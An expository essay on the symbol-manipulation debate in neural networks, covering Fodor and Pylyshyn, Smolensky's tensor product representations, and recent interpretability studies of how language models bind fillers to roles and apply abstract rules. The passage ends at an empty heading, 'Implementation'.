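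Fodor and Pylyshyn describe two machines that can infer A from "A&B". The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears, it writes P. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" that excites another node labelled "A". The expression "A&B" on the tape has "A" as a part, whereas only the node's label does, and changing the labels would not affect how the machine works. To infer C from "C&D", the connectionist machine would need more nodes and another connection, while the classical machine could use the same rule.

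Discrete inputs and outputs do not make a system classical. Suppose a network has to reverse pairs of letters chosen from A, B and C, so that CA becomes AC. It could have nine hidden units, one for each possible pair, each connected to the output for the reversed pair. Its inputs and outputs are discrete, every hidden unit is either on or off, and it never makes a mistake. But the unit for CA shares no parts with the unit for AC or the unit for CB. The network looks up each pair as a whole, so removing the CA unit would not affect how it reverses the other eight.

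Replacing each hidden unit with a pattern over a hundred units would not change this. The pattern for CA would have a hundred parts, but these parts need not represent C or A. Fodor and Pylyshyn also distinguish constituents from features. A network might represent a cup by features such as "has a handle", because cups generally have handles. The word "Mary", by contrast, is part of the sentence "John loves Mary" regardless of what anyone believes about Mary.

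A network could represent a sentence as a set of features that include roles, so that "John loves Mary" becomes "John as subject", "loves" and "Mary as object". This distinguishes it from "Mary loves John". But if "John as subject" and "John as object" are both basic features, they have nothing in common except the wording of their labels. The scheme also fails for longer thoughts. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as "John as someone who loves Mary", would separate these two, but the system would then need about as many basic features as a language has sentences.

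By these standards, a network that reverses letter pairs symbolically needs a state for CA that contains states for C and A, and at least one step that treats them according to their positions. The same step must also work for AB and BC. Under Fodor and Pylyshyn's account of classical systems, the network doesn't have to store an explicit rule for reversal, and it can process both letters at once.

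### Tensor product representations

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that nobody had shown how a connectionist network could have structured representations without simply implementing a classical machine. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way to do this, which he detailed in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990).

The simplest way to combine vectors (lists of numbers) is to add them, but addition ignores order. If a network represents a sentence by adding the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same representation. Smolensky's method therefore divides a structure into fillers, which are its elements, and roles, which are the positions they occupy. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" is a filler and "subject" is its role. Each filler has a vector **f** and each role has a vector **r**. The representation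 of the whole structure is the sum of the filler-role products:

**s** = **f**₁ ⊗ **r**₁ + **f**₂ ⊗ **r**₂ + …

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with pairs of letters. In their simplest case, each letter is a single number, with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and the encoding of CA is (3, 1). We get this result if the role vector for the first position is (1, 0) and the one for the second position is (0, 1):

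CA = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1)

Unbinding means recovering a filler from the sum. With these role vectors, we multiply each number in the encoding by the matching number in the role vector and add the results. The first position gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, which is C. The second gives 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, which is A.

In this case, each letter has its own unit, so the encoding is just a list. The method also works when both letters share both units. Suppose the role vectors are (1, 1) for the first position and (1, −1) for the second. CA is now 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (4, 2), and neither unit has the value 3 or 1. But half the sum of the two activations still gives the first letter, and half their difference gives the second:

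| Pair | Encoding | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA | (4, 2) | 3 (C) | 1 (A) |
| AC | (4, −2) | 1 (A) | 3 (C) |
| BA | (3, 1) | 2 (B) | 1 (A) |
| BB | (4, 0) | 2 (B) | 2 (B) |

The activations (3, 1) stand for CA with the first set of role vectors and BA with the second, so nobody could read the letters from the activations without knowing the roles.

Unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, which for two roles means that neither vector is a multiple of the other. With role vectors (1, 1) and (2, 2), CA and AB would both become (5, 5), and no procedure could tell them apart. McCoy and colleagues add that unbinding can still be very accurate in practice when the role vectors are not independent.

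A filler's vector usually has more than one number. Suppose the vectors are (1, 2) for John, (2, 1) for the girl, (1, 1) for the role of lover and (1, −1) for the role of loved one. The product for John as the lover is (1, 1, 2, 2), and the product for the girl as the loved one is (2, −2, 1, −1). Adding them gives (3, −1, 3, 1) for "John loves the girl" (leaving out the verb). The same method gives (3, 1, 3, −1) for "the girl loves John". To find the lover in the first encoding, we take half the sum of the first two numbers and half the sum of the last two, which gives (1, 2), the vector for John.

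This answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to features that include a role. "John as lover" and "John as loved one" have different vectors, but both are built from the same filler vector for John. A system that can encode John, the girl and the two roles can therefore encode both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John".

Longer expressions need roles inside roles. Smolensky, in *Subsymbolic Computation Theory for the Human Intuitive Processor* (2012), describes expressions as trees that branch in two at each level, and forms the vector for a deep position by multiplying the vectors for the branches that lead to it. A network can then distinguish the lover in the first clause from the lover in the second. But the number of units needed doubles with each level. If every filler has ten numbers, a position one level down needs 20 units and one ten levels down needs 10,240. A finite network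 can therefore represent trees exactly in this way only up to a limited depth.

### Using the structure without taking it apart

A classical symbol manipulator also needs processes that respond to structure. Smolensky showed that multiplying a tree's encoding by a fixed set of weights can extract one of its branches, or swap the left and right branches everywhere in the tree. The letter pairs give a simple example. With the role vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), CA is (4, 2) and AC is (4, −2), so changing the sign of the second activation reverses the pair. This works for all nine pairs because the first activation is the sum of the two letters' values, and the second activation is the first letter's value minus the second letter's.

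A conventional program might swap the letters by reading the first, storing it, moving the second into its place and then writing the stored letter at the end. The network instead needs only two connections, with weights of 1 and −1, and neither of its units stands for a single letter. Its operation depends on the structure of the pair, but it has no sub-step that deals with C alone or A alone.

The basic operations in Smolensky's theory are numerical, such as multiplication. They do not include checking whether two tokens are of the same type or assigning a value to a variable, which are common steps in symbolic programs. A tensor product network can therefore compute the same function as a symbolic procedure without going through its steps, just as two networks can compute XOR in different ways.

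### Are the constituents really there?

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin (1991) replied to Smolensky in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990. They require a classical constituent to be present whenever the whole expression is. Nobody can write "CA" without writing "C". But when the network's activations are (4, 2), no unit has the value 3 for C or 1 for A. We can write (4, 2) as (3, 3) + (1, −1), the contributions of C and A, but also as (4, 0) + (0, 2) or infinitely many other sums. Only the activations can affect the rest of the network. Fodor and McLaughlin conclude that the constituents are not really there, so they cannot cause anything or explain why thought is systematic.

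They also argued that human thought is systematic as a matter of law, so an explanation should show why it has to be systematic, and not only that a network can be. Someone could build a tensor product network that handles CA but not AC. Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, disputes this appeal to necessity. He points out that if it worked against Smolensky, it would probably also rule out every other existing connectionist system. Classical systems have a similar problem, because someone could write a grammar in which C may occur only in the first position. In both cases, systematicity depends on further assumptions about which combinations the system allows.

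Smolensky answers the causal objection by arguing that constituents can explain what a network does without being separate causes. He accepts that activations and weights cause all of the network's behavior. He holds that symbolic descriptions often closely approximate the functions people compute intuitively, but that the processes that compute them have no symbolic description. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, uses this division between levels to argue that networks can explain systematicity without implementing a classical system. Fodor, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), argued that Smolensky's solution still failed, because structures that a network merely encodes cannot explain anything if they have no effects.

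The letter-reversing network shows why both sides can seem right. We can give a complete causal account of one reversal without mentioning letters. The second unit had an activation of 2, the weight was −1, and the result was −2. But this account doesn't explain why the same weight gives the right answer for every pair. To explain that, we need to know that the second activation is always the first letter minus the second. The constituent letters are therefore part of the best explanation of the general ability, even though no single unit represents either one.

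### What evidence could decide the matter?

Interchange interventions rest on the view that C is a cause of the network's answer if changing only C changes the answer in the right way. We can change C to B in CA by subtracting (1, 1) from (4, 2), which gives (3, 1). The network then changes the sign of the second activation to get (3, −1), which represents AB, the right answer for BA. The filler in the first position therefore has its own effect on the answer. In a trained network, researchers would also have to rule out a spurious match, for example by checking that later layers use the direction that distinguishes C from B.

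Another test can distinguish a real combination of fillers and roles from a list of unrelated features such as "C in first position". Suppose A and B contribute (1, 1) and (2, 2) in the first position, and A contributes (1, −1) in the second. If the network uses tensor products and represents each letter as a single number, B must contribute (2, −2) in the second position. If each combination is a basic feature, B's contribution there could be anything. Researchers can therefore estimate the filler and role vectors from some combinations and check whether these vectors predict the others. McCoy and colleagues have since done this with trained networks.

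Damage should also affect the two networks differently. Removing one unit from the nine-unit network stops it from reversing one pair. In the tensor product network, changing the weight of −1 to 1 would make the answers wrong for all six pairs of different letters. AA, BB and CC would still be correct, because they read the same in both directions. Errors that affect a whole role are evidence that many combinations depend on a shared process.

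These tests could show that a network has no constituents of the proposed kind, or that it has constituents that affect its behaviour. Neither the tests nor more data about the network could settle whether a constituent must also occur as a separate physical token, because that depends on what "present" should mean. Fodor and McLaughlin's requirement rules out the letter-reversing network even if it passes every test, since its activations for CA, (4, 2), contain no separate token of C or A. If it does pass, someone who thinks that difference-making is enough will count its constituents as real.

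### Steps that work for any content

Constituent structure is a property of representations, and it doesn't determine how general the computational steps that use them are. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes computations by whether they are content-specific. A step is content-specific if it gives appropriate results only because of the particular things its inputs and outputs represent. For example, an image classifier may respond to one range of pictures with "train" and another with "cherry". We can learn almost nothing about how it should respond to pictures of cherries from how it should respond to pictures of trains.

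A step is non-content-specific if the reason it is appropriate does not depend on the particular contents involved. A person can infer "Abe flies" from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow". The same procedure leads from "All meerkats are skittish" and "Oleg is a meerkat" to "Oleg is skittish".

The nine-unit network reverses letters by content-specific steps, because each connection is right for only one pair, while the change of sign is non-content-specific because it is right for every pair. The difference matters more for longer lists, because a network with a separate hidden unit for each possible list would need 59,049 of them for lists of ten letters from A, B and C. Shea notes that general procedures can also take a great deal of computation, because a system that can apply the same inference to any of its beliefs has to search for the relevant ones.

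Content-specific steps can operate on structured representations. Someone who has met many dogs may go straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" without using the general premise that dogs bark. The thought about Fido has constituents, but the step depends on a learned connection between dogs and barking. A network could therefore have perfect tensor product representations and still process them with steps it has learned only for familiar cases.

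A general procedure does not need sentence-like representations, or even variables. Some game-playing systems add a memory of past situations to a neural network. To evaluate a new situation, such a system averages the rewards that followed the stored ones, giving more weight to those most similar to the new one. Suppose two stored situations were followed by rewards of 10 and 0. If the new situation is three times as similar to the first as to the second, the estimate is 7.5. The calculation is the same whatever the situations contain, but it uses particular memories, which may have very little internal structure.

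All networks multiply activations by weights in the same way, whatever the activations represent, so every network would be non-content-specific if we looked only at its arithmetic. Shea applies his distinction to patterns of activation and what they represent. He thinks image networks mostly take content-specific steps at that level, such as going from a certain arrangement of edges to a certain shape. He cites evidence that some parts of transformers perform more general operations, such as attending to the object of a sentence.

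A symbol-manipulating network needs at least one sub-step that applies the same procedure to many contents, though its other steps can be content-specific. People seem to combine both kinds of step, recognising a sparrow by a learned response to its appearance and then reasoning about it with a rule that would work for any animal.

### Classical and non-classical languages of thought

Fodor called the system of structured mental symbols a language of thought. Piccinini argues that this idea includes several hypotheses with different hardware requirements. Under all of them, some mental representations are like a language. At a minimum, some representations must work like subjects and predicates and combine into something like simple sentences, which can then combine into complex ones.

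According to the classical hypothesis, the brain encodes its language-like representations as strings of digits and processes them by digital computation. Piccinini says supporters usually leave this requirement unstated because they take it for granted. According to the non-classical hypothesis, the brain also has language-like representations but encodes and processes them without digits. By this standard, a tensor product network with graded activations would not be classical even if Fodor and McLaughlin accepted that its constituents were real.

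Sorting things into discrete categories does not show that a system uses digits. Walking, jogging and running are distinct ways of moving, but the brain activity that controls them can still vary continuously instead of falling into the distinct types that digits require. Digits also do not make a representation language-like. A digital photograph is a long string of digits but has no subject or predicate, while a sentence in cursive has both even though its letters run together.

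The two hypotheses imply different sub-steps. In a classical language of thought, the primitive operations, such as finding the word "and" and copying the sentence before it, apply to whole symbols. The system needs components that can hold digits in order and respond to their types. Stronger versions also require a memory separate from the processors, and the strongest require programs stored in that memory. In a non-classical language of thought, the system must combine and change its representations in ways that fit their meanings, but no primitive operation has to apply to a single word. For example, the system could reverse a letter pair by changing the sign of one activation.

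Smolensky's work includes an intermediate case. Because activations are graded, a network can end up with a blend of symbols in one position. With the role vectors used above, the activations (4.1, 1.9) give exactly 3 for the first letter but 1.1 for the second, which is slightly more than an A. Smolensky adds a process that gradually pulls the activations towards the nearest exact encodings, here (4, 2), so the network can finish with discrete symbols even though its processing was continuous. Its results would meet the requirement for distinct types, but most of its sub-steps would not be operations on digits.

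Piccinini concludes that the evidence about brains favours a non-classical language of thought, at least for the processes involved in human language. He also counts large language models as non-classical because they encode information in continuous values, and he points out that they handle language far better than systems built on classical principles. Their performance is good evidence that competence with language doesn't require digital symbols at every stage.

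A language model's text output is digital, like the tape in Fodor and Pylyshyn's classical machine. If a model writes "A and B", the text literally contains an "A", and the next forward pass can use it. The steps inside that pass determine whether the model infers A because of the sentence's form or because it has learned a separate response to that particular sentence.

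## Do trained networks represent and process symbols?

The letter-reversing example used filler and role vectors chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A trained network comes with no list of such vectors, so researchers must test whether its activations follow the same pattern. McCoy and colleagues tried this on small networks and large language models with a method they call DISCOVER. They studied how networks represent structured information, while other researchers have studied how networks process it, such as by looking up the value of a variable or applying a rule to arbitrary words.

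### Replacing an encoder with a formula

Some networks have an encoder, which turns the input into a vector, and a decoder, which turns that vector into the output. DISCOVER replaces everything the encoder does with one formula:

**e** = W(**f**₁ ⊗ **r**₁ + **f**₂ ⊗ **r**₂ + …) + **b**

The part in brackets is a tensor product representation. The matrix W and the constant vector **b** are included because a network might stretch, rotate or shift this representation without losing any of its structure. The researchers choose which fillers and roles to try, and training finds the vectors and the matrix that bring the formula closest to the network's encodings. The researchers then give the vectors the formula produces to the original decoder and count how often its entire output is still correct.

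Their first example is a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, trained to reverse lists of letters. The fillers are the letters, but there are several plausible sets of roles. For the list QMZC, they include:

| Roles | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | first | second | third | fourth |
| From the right | fourth-to-last | third-to-last | second-to-last | last |
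| From both ends | first and fourth-to-last | second and third-to-last | third and second-to-last | fourth and last |
| Neighbours | start and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and end |
| No positions | present | present | present | present |

The formula was at least 99.98% accurate for all ten copies of the network when the roles were positions counted from both ends. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked badly. This makes sense because the output starts with the last letter of the input, whose position from the left changes with the length of the list. The formula failed without positions, as expected when order matters.

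The formula could easily have failed in every version. With roles that count from the left, it requires the encodings of different lists to obey equations such as this one:

QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ

The two Qs cancel and so do the two Ss, which leaves V in the first position, M in the second and Z in the third. An ordinary network doesn't have to satisfy such equations, so a good fit is more informative than a match found with a very flexible alignment map.

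McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. One network was a transformer whose encoder had to pass the whole list to the decoder in a single vector. With roles that count from both ends, average accuracy was at least 0.973 in all 12 combinations of network and task, and above 0.99 in 11 of them. This scheme has only 21 roles, but it did better every time than the scheme that uses neighbouring letters, which has 729, so the number of roles does not explain its success. For networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which input order doesn't matter, the formula without positions worked well.

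A good fit does not show exactly which roles a network uses. Roles that specify an item's position from both ends include its position from the left, so they would also fit a network that used only position from the left. Several other mathematical schemes for binding fillers to roles are also special cases of the formula, and the test cannot tell them apart.

### Sentences in seven language models

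The language models in the study have no separate encoder, and they keep a vector for every token at every layer. McCoy and colleagues therefore began with the vectors at the full stop after a sentence or list, the earliest point where a model has processed all of it. They tested Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b.

For each model, they trained a small transformer to reconstruct the preceding words from the full stop's vector alone. It recovered simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. It typically recovered more than 85% of word lists and more than half of the sentences with varied grammar, where a single wrong word counted as a failure.

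Replacing the full stop's vector with the formula's version gave reconstructions that were about as good or better. For the sentences with varied grammar, accuracy at GPT-OSS's middle layer rose from 0.71 to 0.96. McCoy and colleagues think the model's own vectors follow the filler-role pattern imperfectly, and that the formula removes the noise. Roles based on word order fitted these sentences much better than roles based on grammatical position, so the full stop's vector seems to encode mainly word order.

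These results show that the information is present in this form, but not that the language models use it, because a new network read the vectors.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

To test whether a language model uses the structure, the researchers took GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and replaced its vectors for the input at all 25 layers with vectors from the formula. The model then wrote its answer. Its tasks were to solve arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, draw conclusions from syllogisms, predict the results of short Python programs, and rewrite sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions.

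The most successful version of the formula assumed that each token's vector contains that token and every earlier one, with roles designed for the task. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" would contain "spy" in a role that combines the position of the subject with the position of the object. With these roles, the average accuracy was within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own accuracy on every task. Arithmetic had the largest gap. (GPT-OSS itself was right on 76% of the syllogisms and at least about 94% of the problems in each other task.)

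This success concerns only representations. The formula adds up a separate contribution from each token, so it cannot multiply −6 by 3. If GPT-OSS still gives the right answer, it must do the multiplication in the parts that the researchers did not change. McCoy and colleagues claim that the vectors have the structure that tensor products would give them, not that networks compute tensor products. They compare this to describing a complete feather without explaining how feathers grow.

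### Editing one part of a representation

McCoy and colleagues also edited single symbols in trained networks, by subtracting one filler-role product and adding another:

QMZ − (Z in third place) + (U in third place) = QMU

They took the vector for QMZ from the network and the two products from the formula. In the small networks, edits like this had the intended effect almost every time. In GPT-OSS they tried 31 types of edit, with an average success rate of 90.3%. Some changed a filler and others moved a filler to a new role:

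| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change a number, such as the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list in a program to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

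For example, changing the 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Moving a relative clause can require a verb in the answer to change from singular to plural, and GPT-OSS usually made that change too. Since most of the rates in the table are well above the average, some of the other edits must have worked less well.

McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula only to the network's activations, and the edits worked without further training. Spurious matches are therefore less of a worry than in a search for an alignment map, which chooses directions because of their effect on the output.

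In GPT-OSS, editing only the vectors of the word in question was nearly as effective as the full edit for changing a filler, but much less effective for changing a role. The model therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word's position and the structure of the sentence across many positions.

### Combinations that the formula has not met

McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the networks combine fillers with roles or treat "C in third place" as one indivisible feature. They refitted the formula on lists that lacked certain combinations, such as C in third place, then tested it on lists that contained them.

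Even with indivisible features, the formula could do fairly well by elimination. Suppose the list is AMCDQW, and the formula was fitted to lists that never had A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. It can place M, Q and W, which leaves three letters for three gaps. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to fill the gaps, so a guess would be right one time in six. With n new combinations of letter and position, the chance is 1/n!.

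The formula clearly beat this baseline for the full stops in all seven language models, for GPT-OSS on five of its six tasks (all but arithmetic), and for every pairing of small network and task except a transformer that took letters alternately from the two ends of a list. Its advantage was clearest when several combinations of filler and role were new. Noise might explain the two exceptions, but in these cases the networks could also be using indivisible features. The other results are good evidence that the networks build representations of different combinations from shared fillers and roles.

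### Looking up a value

A classical symbol manipulator also needs processes that use this structure. One of the simplest is variable binding, which connects a name to a value so the system can find the value later. A conventional computer stores the value at a memory address and uses the name to find the address. Transformers have no built-in operation for this, but they need something similar to answer "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?"

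Earlier studies suggested that language models rely on the order in which things are mentioned. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a text in which box A contains an apple, box B a banana and box C cherries. When someone asks about the fruit in box B, the model identifies B as the second box and retrieves information about the second fruit. This procedure works for any contents, but it finds the fruit by its position in the order rather than by the name "B".

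Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine this positional method with two others. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. In their main illustration, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the final token's activations from the second run into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. Each method predicts a different result:

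| What the copied activations specify | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The second pair (positional method) | jam |
| The pair that contains Ann (lexical method) | ale |
| The word "pie" itself (reflexive method) | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

The reflexive method is needed because each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "Tim" therefore contains no information about "tea". To answer "Who loves tea?", the model cannot search for a name marked with "tea", so it first has to use "tea" to find a pointer to "Tim".

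In lists of 20 groups, each with three connected items, the positional method determined the models' answers about groups at the beginning and end. In the middle, where the models relied more on the other two methods, it accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring groups. A causal model combining all three methods agreed 95% with the language models' next-token probabilities. Language models therefore bind names to values, but one of their main methods becomes unreliable in long lists, unlike a lookup by memory address.

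Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts that give several facts about each person. For example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In the middle layers of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations for the cities form a rough grid. One direction encodes whether the city belongs to the first or second person, and the other whether it belongs to the first or second relation. Berlin is in the cell for the second person and the second relation.

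When Dai and colleagues moved a city's activations across the grid, the model's preference for that city was highest in the correct cell and declined smoothly with distance from its centre. Disturbing the activations along the grid's two directions greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions made little difference. The cells work like roles and the cities like fillers, so these results fit well with McCoy and colleagues' account. They also show that the roles can have parts of their own.

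### Following a chain of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with about 38 million parameters from scratch, so that they could watch the ability develop. It read programs of 17 lines, which ended with a question about one variable. A much shorter program might be:

k = 2
j = k
w = j
#w

The last line is a query for the value of w. To answer 2, the network has to trace w to j, j to k, and k to 2. The real programs had chains of up to four steps and also included irrelevant assignments.

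The network first learned only that the answer should be a number. Its accuracy then jumped from 12% to 56%, mainly because it began to give the number on the first or second line. This shortcut often gave the right answer because long chains tended to start on those lines. Much later in training, accuracy jumped again and eventually exceeded 99.9%.

Interchange interventions showed that the trained network followed a chain by moving the number from one line to the next over successive layers, until it reached the final question. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps. Swapping only the few dimensions that encoded a number had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping those that encoded a variable name did so 87% of the time. The network therefore has steps that apply to many different contents. Since each step uses further layers, this method would fail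 on a long enough chain.

The network also kept one of its shortcuts. If the answer was on the first line, an early layer still moved the number almost directly to the output position. When this shortcut would have given the wrong answer, the general method overrode it.

### Applying a rule to arbitrary words

A harder test is whether a model can infer a rule and apply it to words that have nothing to do with the rule. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third. The examples "cat dog cat" and "pen sky pen" follow the rule ABA, so "lamp fox" should continue with "lamp". Under the other rule, ABB, it would continue with "fox". The researchers chose the tokens at random so that associations between words wouldn't help. Llama was right 95%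 of the time.

They identified three groups of attention heads that solve the problem in three steps. Heads in early layers represent the third word of each example by its role, which is A if it repeats the first word and B if it repeats the second. Heads in the middle layers use the examples to predict the role of the missing word. Heads in later layers find the word with this role in the unfinished example and copy it.

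To separate roles from words, the researchers compared texts such as "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat". The final "cat" has role A in the first text and role B in the second. Copying the early heads' output for that final word from one text to the other moved the model's answer towards the other rule. Removing the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers started with the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads to get this effect.

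The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the output of the first two groups of heads still contained traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues therefore think the model carries out the three steps only approximately. They suggest this may help explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

### What makes these mechanisms emerge?

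Llama's designers did not build in any of these roles, so either its architecture or its training data must have encouraged them. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) compared the two explanations by training networks from scratch on a similar task with one example per problem. They calculated the average difference between the activations for the example's third word under ABA and ABB. Adding this difference to the activations for an ABA problem should make the network answer as if the rule were ABB. The flip rate is how often this happens.

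| What varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 100 words | 5% | 500 words or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words that had only one role in training | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The last row shows the effect of what Li and Webb call role-token bias. If some words occur only as A and all others only as B, a network can learn each word's role and ignore the relations between words. Networks trained on such data did well on ordinary test problems. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, so that words that had always been A became B, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those with a larger vocabulary still did well.

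More training could make up for a lack of variety. Networks with 50 or 100 words at first solved the task without a high flip rate, but the rate rose sharply when training continued long after they became accurate. This resembles the delayed change in networks that learn modular addition.

The architecture mattered much less. When Li and Webb removed three features of transformers that might help with symbols, one at a time, flip rates stayed at about 90% or higher. A plain layered network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, although it needed about twice as much training. In a second task, where networks had to connect people with their attributes, more varied data again raised the flip rate, and a network without attention again reached 100%.

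A high flip rate shows that the network has a variable that determines which rule it follows and does not depend on particular words. This is a fairly modest part of symbol manipulation, because with two rules the variable needs only two values and does not have to combine with anything to form an expression. The small transformers also developed only the first of Llama's three groups of heads. They applied the rule by rotating their activations so that the output layer could read the right word. It is unknown how the network without attention applies the rule.

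### Is binding enough?

Hummel and Heaton (2025) set a higher standard in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, arguing that brains need more than binding for symbolic thought. A cat that enters an unfamiliar room can bind "safe to walk on" to a particular surface, but it does not do algebra. Hummel and Heaton propose two further requirements and support them with 17 simulations.

The first requirement is the ability to represent relations with more than one open place, such as "x fits inside y". These relations can contain other relations, as in "Mary knows that the nucleus is larger than the electron". The second requirement is the ability to map one set of relations onto another, as students do when they match the quantities in a physics problem to the letters in f = ma.

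By this standard, the processing experiments cover only part of what a symbol manipulator should do. Finding out what Ann loves or where Jose lives mainly tests binding. The ABA task requires a simple mapping between examples, but it has no relations inside relations. McCoy and colleagues' sentences include nested clauses, so their results are evidence that GPT-OSS represents some nesting, but their method does not explain how the model processes it.

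### Altered problems

If a model follows a general procedure, its answer should change when a small change to a problem changes the correct answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes several such tests, based on tasks that psychologists use to find out whether children understand false beliefs. In one task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate inside. In 2023, Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original test but often got the person's belief wrong in the new version. Another group found in 2023 that large models such as GPT-4 could work out what one character believes about another character's belief, but not always when the researchers reworded or altered the problem.

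Memorised answers could explain this pattern, since the original tasks were probably in the training data. But memorisation cannot explain all of GPT-4's success, because it solved about as many of 40 newly written false-belief problems as six-year-old children do. Missing knowledge may also explain some of the failures. In 2025, Pi and colleagues found that models corrected many of their errors on Ullman's problems when the text stated what someone could see through a transparent bag. In those cases, the models seem to have had trouble working out what the person could see, rather than reasoning about beliefs.

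GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so their failures do not show whether current models still fail on the same altered problems. Higher scores on the original versions would not show that the weakness has gone. Finding out requires testing current models on new variations.

### Structure without generalisation

Failures with new combinations seem harder to reconcile with filler-role representations. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen, who trained networks to turn English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks that had met "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. If a network combines a vector for "hedgehog" with a vector for the object role, it should handle "hedgehog" as an object easily.

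The success of McCoy and colleagues' formula on new combinations is consistent with this result, because they withheld those combinations only from the formula. The networks' training data included them. Training might give a network well-organised representations of familiar combinations without giving it a general way to build new ones. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with a table that stores one vector for each word. After training, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" may come close to "queen". But if "queen" never occurs in the training text, training does not move its vector to the right place, and the equation fails.

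Another possible explanation is that networks bind fillers to roles imprecisely. In *Attention as Binding*, a conceptual paper with no new experiments of this kind, Dhayalkar (2026) interprets attention as an approximate way to retrieve a filler by its role. Attention produces a weighted mixture of the information at different positions. Suppose a model has to retrieve what Ann loves and gives a weight of 0.9 to "pie" and 0.1 to "jam". The result is close enough to "pie" to be useful. If the roles are more alike, the weights might be 0.5 and 0.4, and the model could easily confuse the two. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results for the middle of long lists look like a failure of this kind, although Dhayalkar's interpretation does not predict how often such failures should occur.

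### Shortcuts alongside general procedures

A more sceptical view is that language models have no general procedures, only a large collection of narrow rules of thumb that together cover most problems. Experiments on small networks partly support this view, since the networks learn shortcuts when shortcuts improve performance on the training data. But the experiments also show that a network can contain both a shortcut and a general procedure. Wu and colleagues' transformer answered more than 99.9% of its test questions correctly while using its first-line shortcut, which only interventions could reveal. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network always uses a general procedure, and finding a shortcut is weak evidence that the network has no general procedure.

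There is good evidence that large models have general procedures for a few simple tasks, such as completing an ABA pattern, but it does not show how much of their reasoning depends on these procedures. Li and Webb's results suggest that shortcuts are most likely where particular words almost always play the same role in the training text. A model could handle "The doctor treated the patient" by relying on what doctors and patients usually do, so "The patient treated the doctor" is a better test of whether it uses sentence structure.

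## Is a symbolic description exact, approximate or only useful?

When McCoy and colleagues replaced a language model's vectors with ones built from fillers and roles, the model behaved almost as it had before. This result is compatible with three views of the symbols. They might be the real computation, with the network as the hardware that runs it. They might approximate a process that only the activations and weights describe exactly. Or they might not exist, and a better theory would leave them out. Philosophers and cognitive scientists set out these positions in the late 1980s, in a debate about models of the mind.

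### Implementation

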